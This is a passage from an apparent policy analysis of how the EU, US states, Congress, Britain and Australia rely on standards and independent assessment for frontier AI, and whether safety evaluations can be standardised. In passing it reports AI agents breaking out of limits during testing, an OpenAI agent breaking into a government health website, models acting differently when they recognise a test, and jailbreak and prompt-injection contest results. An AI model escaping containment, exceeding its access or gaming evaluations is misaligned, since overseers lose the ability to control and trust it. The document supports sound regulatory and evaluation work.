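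The commercial argument is reasonable for draft texts, which the standards bodies will later sell, but much weaker for a list of the experts' employers. The Commission could also ask for that list without banning experts with conflicts of interest. People can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but by then they have missed the discussions in which the committee rejected other options.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took some of these points seriously. In April 2026, her *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* noted that the Court had not ruled either way on minutes or lists of participants. But in her decision of 25 November she found no maladministration. According to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable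 and reviews the substance of their work. She encouraged the Commission to press them for more openness and made several suggestions, but the decision remains with the Commission.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their providers must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, but no harmonised standard specifies which protocols to use. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested one.

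Article 56 provides for codes of practice in the meantime. The AI Office organised the drafting of the Code. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the work, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. Drafting began in September 2024 and ended on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline. JTC 21 needed more than three years from the first request to its first published standard, but the Code's drafters did not have to win a vote of national bodies. They too faced complaints about access. Corporate Europe Observatory objected that model developers had separate workshops with the drafters.

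OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Under the safety and security chapter, a developer must write down how it will manage systemic risks, including cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, loss of control over the model, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Before release, the developer evaluates the model, decides whether the risks are acceptable and reports to the AI Office. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.

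The Code has standardised the steps of an evaluation much more than the measurements. It calls for rigorous, reproducible evaluations and suggests several types, such as question sets, simulated tasks and attempts to break the safeguards. But it does not prescribe particular tests, and each developer defines the level of risk it will accept. Two signatories could test for cyberattack skills with different tasks and limits, and both could comply.

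Even the steps in the Code need interpretation. One commitment requires developers to assign responsibility for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses that commitment's wording, context and purpose, as a lawyer would with a statute. It also compares the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a detailed checklist. Developers that want to avoid trouble with the AI Office have good reason to follow such studies, even though they are not binding.

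A provider may rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act, but only a cited standard gives a presumption of conformity. The Code therefore protects providers less than a standard would, and leaves the Commission freer to respond when a test becomes obsolete. Suppose a provider tests a model for cyberattack skills with tasks that turn out to be far too easy. If the tasks came from a cited standard, the Commission would have to presume that the evaluation met the law, and might need to restrict the standard before it could demand a better test from everyone. If the provider chose the tasks under the Code, the Commission could more easily conclude that they did not reflect the state of the art.

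A developer that has not signed the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The original Act also let the Commission approve a code by a legal act and give it "general validity" across the EU, without defining the effect on companies that had refused to sign. The 2026 amendment removed that power before the Commission had used it on the Code, on the grounds that codes have too limited a legal effect to need formal approval. Common specifications for general-purpose models remain possible under Article 41, but the Commission must first request a harmonised standard, which it has not done.

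The Code may also require less than the Act does, so a developer that follows the Code cannot be certain that it has met every duty in the Act. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that the Ombudsman examined possible gaps between the two, including on reporting energy use. In October 2026 she closed an inquiry on the subject by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

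The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, test the model or appoint experts to test it, and order the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

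## Frontier AI laws and proposals in the United States, Britain and Australia

None of the main frontier AI laws and proposals in the United States, Britain or Australia requires developers to follow a named technical standard. California requires the largest developers to explain how they use standards. A bill in Congress would license outside assessors and let them propose their own tests. Three AI companies plan to set up their own standards body. The American and British governments publish voluntary guidance. Australia has promised binding "AI Standards" but has not drafted them.

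### What developers must disclose

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in 2025. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) reports that the act places additional duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, implement and publish a "frontier AI framework" setting out how they manage their models' risks. According to the legislature's summary, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53*, the framework must describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

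This requires a developer to describe its practices but lets it choose them. A developer could write that it follows ISO/IEC 42001 for managing its AI work and uses its own tests for dangerous capabilities. It could probably also write that it has found no suitable standard for measuring cyberattack skills. But the developer must implement the framework it publishes, so a promise to follow a standard has some legal force. Each developer in effect chooses which standards bind it, and can change its choice later.

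One other provision of SB 53 mentions standards. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model" to reflect, among other things, "widely accepted national and international standards". The legislature still has to act on the recommendation, so a new standard cannot change the law's scope by itself.

The main argument for this light approach is that nobody yet knows which safety practices work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a dilemma in which a government may entrench bad rules by acting too early or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting. SB 53 lets the companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, while officials check their claims. Published frameworks could also show a future standards committee what developers already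 do.

The weakness of this approach is that officials can check whether a company kept its promises more easily than whether the promises were good enough. If one developer promises to test whether its models help with biological weapons before every release, and another promises to do so once a year, both may comply. Ziosi and colleagues accept that more should follow SB 53, and want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a similar approach.

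### Credit in court

A few states reward companies for following standards. Texas's 2025 AI law, as enacted, gives a legal defence to a company that finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's risk management profile for generative AI, or with another recognised framework. The words "most recent version" make this a dynamic reference. NIST wrote the profile as voluntary guidance, but can now change the terms of the Texas defence by revising it. Colorado's 2024 AI law, in its original form, offered a similar defence to companies that followed NIST's general framework for AI risk or ISO/IEC 42001.

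These documents mostly describe how an organisation should manage risk, so a company could qualify for the protection without showing that its model had passed any particular test. Both laws also mainly address harms such as discrimination, not catastrophes.

California considered a much stronger safe harbour in SB 813, a bill promoted by an organisation called Fathom, which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists as the bill's source. In an early version, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

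Legislators dropped the presumption. A later version would have created a state commission to write the standards for assessing models, but legislators dropped the commission too. According to a paper from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the commission's standards would have included minimum standards based on California law and "advanced" standards for systems that went well beyond it.

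Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This resembles Washington State's rule that a jury may consider whether a product met an industry standard. California's rule gives developers less reason to pay for an audit than a presumption would have, but injured people do not have to begin by disproving a private certifier's judgement.

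The wording gives weight to having had an audit and does not mention passing it. A law firm's summary on Mondaq calls the exact meaning unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also help an injured person's case if the auditor had warned about the fault that later caused the injury, because that person's lawyers would want the jury to see the report.

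### California's auditors

SB 813's companion law, AB 1405, controls who may audit AI. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A registered auditor must give the agency a written operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those of ISO and NIST. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or audit a company in which they have a financial interest, and they must keep their reports for ten years.

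SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of auditors called independent verification organisations, or IVOs. An applicant tells the agency which "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. The agency must consider existing standards when it decides what qualifies an applicant. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

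Legislators also changed what a covered audit examines. An earlier version of SB 813 defined it as a check on whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. In the final version, the auditor assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. An auditor might therefore confirm that a company ran its cyberattack tests on schedule without judging their quality. An IVO should be able to judge that too, because the agency chooses IVOs for their expertise in assessing a model's risks.

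SB 813 lets an IVO accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but not a fee that depends on the result. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though the IVO still has a reason to please a client that could hire it again.

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order to speed them up. The agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 required. According to Mondaq, the order also asked the agency for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on much more intrusive ideas, including stationing IVOs inside frontier AI companies, having them verify the companies' safety frameworks, and a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models.

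### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would make independent assessment compulsory for the largest developers across the United States. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, each of which also has the duties of the tiers below it:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
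|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model and notify the government of serious incidents |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year to check compliance |
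| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

Section 3 would give a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to issue licensing rules. An organisation applying to become an IVO would have to submit a plan that names its proposed benchmarks and methods and explains how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.

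The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if "evolution of technology renders the IVO's methods obsolete", or if models that the IVO verified turn out to lack adequate protection against catastrophe. In the second case, the IVO can avoid revocation by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer failed to carry out.

Section 4 covers disclosure and is close to California's SB 53. A large developer must explain how its framework incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". This wording omits "standards", a word that appears twice in the equivalent phrase in SB 53. The practical difference may be small, but a developer could more easily cite a practice that a few companies share and no standards body has voted on. The auditor checks each year whether the developer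 followed its framework.

Section 5 also requires the IVO to decide whether the developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophe is an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

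The IVO reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the IVO must send a fresh report within a week. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model.

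An IVO cannot itself suspend a model. The bill does not directly penalise a developer for rejecting a recommendation, though the Under Secretary's regulations might require corrective action in some circumstances. Leaving coercive decisions to officials should help the scheme survive a challenge under the private nondelegation doctrine.

### Why the bill names no standard

Suppose an IVO tests for cyberattack skills in 2027 with 100 tasks, and by 2028 every new model can solve them all. If a federal regulation had incorporated those tasks by static reference, the Under Secretary would have to propose a new rule to replace them, take comments and publish a final one. OSHA has still not finished that process for its 1969 forklift standard. Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO would have to find harder tasks or lose its licence. Several IVOs could also try different methods at once, so one badly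 designed test would not mislead the government about every developer.

Results from IVOs that use different tests are hard to compare. For example, two very large developers might hire different IVOs. One IVO gives a model 50 cyberattack tasks with one attempt at each, and the model completes 10. The other gives its model 50 different tasks with ten attempts at each, and the model completes 25. The second model may be more dangerous, or it may just have had easier tasks and more attempts. Both IVOs could report that the risk was acceptable, and an official reading the two reports could not tell which model needed more attention.

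The definition of acceptable risk makes this worse because it gives no figure. An IVO that expects a model to speed up medical research could accept a larger chance of disaster than an IVO that doesn't. Since developers choose which IVO to hire, they may favour the one that accepts more risk.

The bill contains some protection against this. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, would report every year on whether there were enough IVOs and whether they were independent. But revoking a licence is a drastic step, especially if only two or three organisations can do the work, and an official may hesitate to do it just because a test is becoming outdated.

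The bill would also make an IVO immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving a model it assessed, except where its "willful misconduct" caused death or serious injury. An IVO that followed the rules could not, by definition, have committed such misconduct. Without some protection, it might be hard to find anyone willing to risk being sued over a billion-dollar disaster. But in the *Hydrolevel* case, the Supreme Court reasoned that the threat of liability gives a private body a reason to watch its own people. Under this bill, that incentive would have to come mostly from the threat of losing the licence.

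The Under Secretary could reduce the comparability problem without any new law. Section 3 calls for "minimum requirements for assessments", which could include a common set of tests that every IVO must run alongside its own. If a suitable consensus standard existed by then, the 1996 law on federal use of such standards would push the Under Secretary towards adopting it. Section 8, on emergency orders, could also bring standard methods into use. If the Secretary of Commerce has published relevant methods, the Secretary must apply them before making the formal finding of imminent risk that a final order requires. So the FRONTIER Act would postpone the choice of a standard test, and officials might face it within a few years.

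Developers would have to publish each IVO's report, but could remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety, and the government's copies would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. Some of this secrecy is justified, because developers can train a model to pass a published test.

The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, independent verification or incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, which names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. Developers would get the single national rule that boiler makers wanted in 1911. But a state could no longer step in when the federal rules were late or weak, as Texas did with its winter rule for power plants. California's AB 1405 might survive because it regulates auditors rather than developers.

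### A standards authority set up by AI companies

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers. The body would test frontier models for cyber, biological and "deception" risks. AI companies would fund it, and the US government would back it. Independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

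TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a plan under which companies would at first voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", models from any country "would be required to pass" them to enter the US market. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

The voluntary stage has an advantage over writing a test straight into law, because the body could discover that a test was useless before anyone's right to sell a model depended on it. But it would also let companies influence tests that might later bind them and their competitors. Once passing became compulsory, a federal agency would need the power to review and change the body's tests.

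Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the plan, though Musk called it only a good starting point. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that frontier models needed outside control but wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. TechCentral points out that Hassabis did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. Other critics feared that the plan would make it easier for the US government to switch off models it disliked.

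Two months later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most details come from anonymous sources who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises the site's report. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and its standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors.

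The companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but they decided to go ahead without it after a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. This makes their plan less like FINRA than the comparison suggests, because FINRA gets its power over brokers from a law and the SEC's approval. An authority with neither would be closer to ASME in 1915, which had a boiler code that nobody had to follow.

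Hassabis had hoped for a working body by the end of 2026, and later reports gave a target of late 2026 or early 2027, but the Authority had apparently not launched by early December. Its governance is also unsettled. In September the working group was considering several well-known people for chief executive, but it was unclear whether the Authority would keep the mostly independent board Hassabis had proposed, or what it could do to a member that broke its rules.

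Supporters of a company-led body can argue that developers understand the models best and can change a test in weeks. Critics doubt that developers would write tests their own products might fail. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, worried that companies seeking an exemption from competition law to coordinate on safety might be "moat digging". Musk suggested that companies test one another's models before release, which would supply plenty of expertise but also let a company delay its rival's product. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought companies already had strong reasons to move at a safe pace without coordinating.

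At the end of September, the White House obtained voluntary promises instead of issuing the stalled order. Musk, Zuckerberg, Amodei and other executives signed an accord described as "morally binding". Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) lists the commitments, which include internal monitoring teams, independent external assessments, and board committees to follow up on the audits. The reported commitments do not include a common test. A new White House task force, whose remit includes standards, has 120 days to recommend the federal government's next steps, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

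### Government guidance in Washington and London

The US government already has a centre for AI standards, which began as the AI Safety Institute within NIST. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) but left its main tasks much the same, as FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* explains. In September 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

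NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* cannot make developers do anything. It says its job is to test models under voluntary agreements with companies, write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

Some of NIST's recent guidance could be used to write a standard. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", which is how much an AI model improves a person's ability to do something, such as work with a dangerous virus. In October 2026, CAISI and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents break out of their limits during training or testing. The practices include confirming that an agent is contained before letting it resume work, according to ExecutiveGov's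 *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST also began a programme in July that tests models on data kept hidden from outsiders.

CAISI is also supposed to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards, which may make other countries wary of its work. A foreign government could reasonably ask whether a CAISI test was the best available or the one that American developers found easiest to pass.

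Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also works without legal powers. On 12 October 2026 it published a plan to develop best practice with AI companies that "could later inform formal technical standards". *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026) states that AISI is not seeking to mandate requirements. It argues that AI has improved faster than the practices for managing its risks, and that some dangers now appear while a model is still in development, so a test just before release would come too late. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) likewise describes the guidance as covering gaps during training as well as evaluation.

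Starting with best practice lets engineers try a method before a committee settles its wording, and companies may share more with an institute that cannot punish them. But they can also stop sharing, and AISI depends on voluntary agreements with mostly American companies because Britain has no major AI developer of its own. In September 2026 it disclosed that Anthropic was not giving anyone outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete.

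Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has since confirmed that AISI is testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology cannot assume it will always have access. Testers need to work with the newest models to write useful standards for them, so losing access would damage AISI's standards work as well as its testing. In December Narayan said Britain would pursue common technical standards through the G20, according to Asianet Newsable's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*.

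### Australia's AI Standards

Australia wants to introduce binding rules without a voluntary stage first. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate safety and security duties for every frontier AI company operating in the country, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". On the same day it published recommendations from a review of an incident in which an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health website. The government called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

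The duties will appear in what the government calls the Australian AI Standards. Despite the name, these would be legal obligations set by the state, not technical standards from a standards body. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties. Companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
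- allow independent evaluation
- report incidents to the government rapidly
- publish a safety and security framework
- "respond to updated standards and rules as technologies change"

Each of the six matches a recommendation that a parliamentary committee made in October. The health website incident supports making them compulsory, since a government has little to enforce when a company that only promised to report discloses too little. But Australia risks writing the duties before anyone knows how to measure compliance. The announcement did not define a frontier AI company, a serious risk or a reportable incident, or specify what an independent evaluator could demand to see.

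The government also has to decide how far to protect companies that report their own failures. The parliamentary committee wanted limits on using voluntarily disclosed information against the company that supplied it. The government has agreed to explore similar limits but has not promised them. Such a rule would create a narrow safe harbour for companies that report problems, rather than for companies that follow a standard.

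The sixth duty could matter most. If "updated standards" means rules that the new regulator issues, Australian officials would control every change. If it means technical standards as outside bodies revise them, the law would contain a dynamic reference, and a committee at ISO or a company-led authority in the United States could change what Australia requires. The Australian AI Safety Institute is meant to provide expertise as global standards change, so it could review each revision before it became binding, much as the American nuclear regulator does with ASME's code. The government has not yet said whether the institute will have that power.

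## Whether AI safety evaluations can be written as a standard

Australia has promised penalties for AI companies that fail to manage serious risks, so its new regulator will need a way to tell which companies have failed. Many tests that help engineers find faults are too weak to decide this. If a regulator bans a model for scoring 21 when the limit is 20, the developer's lawyers will ask what the score measures, whether another laboratory would have got 19, and who set the limit.

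A test should meet five conditions before a law relies on it. The table applies them to the water test for boilers and to a misuse test, in which testers ask an AI model for help with crimes and count how often it helps.

| Condition | Boiler water test | AI misuse test |
|---|---|---|
| A defined quantity | Pressure in psi, and whether the shell leaks | Share of requests the model helps with, if graders agree on what "help" means |
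| The same result on repetition and in another laboratory | Two inspectors with working gauges should agree | The score can change with the wording, the number of tries, the software and the grader |
| A shown link to real harm | A shell that bursts under steam can kill the people near it | An answer adds danger only if it lets somebody do what they otherwise couldn't |
| A justified pass mark | 1.5 times the working pressure, a margin engineers chose after decades of explosions | Each developer chooses its own |
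| Resistance to gaming | Nobody can make steel that is strong only on the day of the test | A developer can train on the questions, and a model may act differently if it recognises a test |

A shell with a slowly growing crack can pass the boiler test and fail years later, but an inspector who rejects a leaking boiler can show the leak as the reason.

### What counts as a failure

Government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Members have run three joint tests, mostly to learn how to test. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, in which members put harmful requests to two models in ten languages. An AI model graded the answers, and then people did too.

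One request concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* and was meant to catch models that help people infringe copyright. The Canadian team pointed out that the poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016. The same answer could therefore be a failure in one country and harmless in another.

In another prompt, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named man. The model explained that the test needed hair with the root attached and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI grader accepted this as factual advice with a warning, while the human grader thought it encouraged the user. Answers that began with a warning and then helped were the most common cause of such disagreements. The AI and human graders disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese.

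The third joint test covered agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that AI graders disagreed with humans on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. Some agents started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. Humans failed these agents for starting the task, but some AI graders passed them because they hadn't finished it. The humans also disagreed among themselves, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

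A committee could settle many of these questions with a one-sentence rule, such as "An agent fails if it takes any step towards the harmful task." Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* concludes from the second joint test that testers should standardise their grading criteria in advance. Standards bodies routinely do this kind of work. The criteria would still contain value judgements, but all testers would apply the same ones.

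### The same model in different laboratories

In the first joint test, in 2024, teams from Singapore, Britain and the United States gave the same open model a set of school maths problems. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Singapore's team scored the model at 89.9% and the American team at 96.4%. The teams compared their code and logs, and traced the gap to how their software read the model's answers and how much room it gave the model to reason. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

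Scores on a reading test were harder to reconcile. They ranged from 73.3% to 82.7%, and the American team, which got the highest score, had asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions they gave it. None of the teams had made a mistake. Lawmakers concerned about dangerous capabilities would probably want the higher figure, because a determined criminal would also work on the instructions. But that figure depends partly on how skilled the testers are and how long they keep trying.

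In the third test, teams from Britain, Australia and the EU gave two models hacking puzzles and varied the set-up. Most changes made little difference. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect on the success rate in the main statistical analysis, though one model did worse when the testers made its output more random. A standard may therefore not have to specify every setting.

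The choice of puzzles mattered far more. The better model solved about two-thirds of the puzzles in InterCode and about a tenth of those in Cybench. If a law banned models that solved more than 20% of the puzzles in "a recognised cyberattack test", both models would be banned if tested on InterCode but allowed if tested on Cybench.

Faults in the tests also distorted the scores. The instructions for one puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's, though some of those attempts would have failed anyway. In a test of dangerous capabilities, such faults make a model look safer than it is, so the developer has little reason to report them.

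Taking part in a joint test is also different from repeating one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that in the second exercise, Kenya graded the Kiswahili answers but did not choose the models, define the measures or rerun the test. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and only Japan and Australia ran their own versions. A legal test would require several laboratories to work from the written instructions alone, without weekly calls to sort out differences.

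### One try or many

A model can fail a task on one attempt and complete it on the next with nothing changed. In the hacking exercise, two models each had ten attempts at every InterCode puzzle. One model solved 49% of the puzzles on some attempts but not on others, and the other did so on 57%. A criminal with ten attempts needs only one success, so an average score understates the danger.

For safeguards the problem is reversed, because one lapse can be enough to cause harm. If a model refuses a certain harmful request nine times out of ten, a single try will usually make it look safe. But if the tries are independent, it has only about a 35% chance of refusing ten times in a row.

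Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability* urged the American standards agency to treat reliability as an objective in its own right, because accuracy alone is not enough. A standard could do this by requiring testers to report both the share of tasks a model completes at least once over repeated attempts and the share it completes every time. Testers would not need a huge number of repeats, because Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

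Imperfect tests can still separate very different models. Seah and colleagues report that in the third joint test, one agent passed about 46% of the safety tasks on average and the other about 23%, and the first did better in every language. A stricter grader would have changed both scores but probably not the order. Two models only a few points apart would be harder to rank, because the order could depend on which tasks the testers chose. A regulator could use such results to decide which models to examine first, long before the tests were good enough to certify a model as safe.

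### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose testers ask a model for help with a cyberattack 300 times and it refuses every time. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 4.9%. The testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general:

> highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean trials

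Even a 1% failure rate can produce many harmful answers when a model is widely used. If the model receives ten million such requests a year, that rate means 100,000 harmful answers, while a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 100. To show that the rate is that low, testers need about 300,000 trials without a failure, and a single failure raises the number to roughly 474,000. At an assumed $10 a trial, 300,000 trials cost $3 million, and the developer may release a new version before the testers finish.

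The grader adds its own errors. If it detects only 70% of failures, 300 apparently clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 1.4%. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand safe answers, the larger test produces about 300 false alarms for people to check.

This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Testers often violate independence by repeating prompts. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that when a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each, all eight attempts had the same outcome on 93 of them. If responses to harmful requests are similarly consistent, repeating 30 prompts ten times reveals little more than asking each once, and 30 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10%.

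The total score in that experiment was very stable, with 103 successes out of 512 in one session and 97 in the next, which is less variation than the usual formula for independent trials would predict. But a stable score on one set of tasks doesn't show how the model would perform on others, so a laboratory could reproduce its own result perfectly and still be wrong about the model.

Test prompts can also be independent of one another but unlike those the model will receive in use. In the second joint test, safeguards were generally weakest against "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. At least one of the two models handled only about half of these safely in Japanese, Korean or Kiswahili. Three hundred plain requests in English would miss many of the failures that test found.

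This arithmetic is least reliable for deliberate attacks, because attackers learn. In a month-long contest in 2025 that Gray Swan (2025), a security company, ran with Britain's AI Security Institute, people made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. That average includes all the failed guesses people made before finding a prompt that worked. Someone who has found one can reuse it or post it online, and the next attempt may be almost certain to succeed. In another contest, reported in Gray Swan's *Latest News* in March 2026, 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models by hiding instructions in material that the AI would read, and every model failed at least once.

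The failure rate depends on who is attacking, so running more trials doesn't solve the problem. A standard could instead specify the attackers' skill, tools and time, and require testers to report how long the first successful attack took. Laboratories already rate safes this way. A TL-30 rating means that a safe resisted a skilled attacker with tools for 30 minutes, not that it can't be opened.

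### From a score to a danger threshold

A model that answers virology questions correctly doesn't necessarily help a novice make a virus. The novice also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and might have found the same facts in a library. To measure how much the model helps, researchers can run an "uplift" study, which compares people who have the model with people who have, for example, only internet search. These studies are slow, and for the most dangerous tasks they have to use harmless substitutes.

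Automated tests are much cheaper, so testers may be tempted to measure whatever a machine can score instead of the ability they care about, as NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes. A law that specified one automated score would make that substitution permanent.

Even a good uplift study would not supply a pass mark. A rough calculation of the expected harm might be:

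> people who try × increase in their chance of success × harm from each success

An uplift study estimates the second term, but only for people like its participants. Intelligence agencies might estimate the first, with a lot of guesswork. Somebody must then decide how much expected harm to accept for the model's benefits. Boiler engineers faced a similar choice with decades of explosions to learn from, but AI regulators have no comparable record linking test scores to later harm.

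For now, developers set the thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve companies had published safety policies, and its original survey found that every policy it studied defined capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to help build biological weapons. These policies can affect whether a model is released. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. But OpenAI wrote those standards and ran the review itself, and it could change either one.

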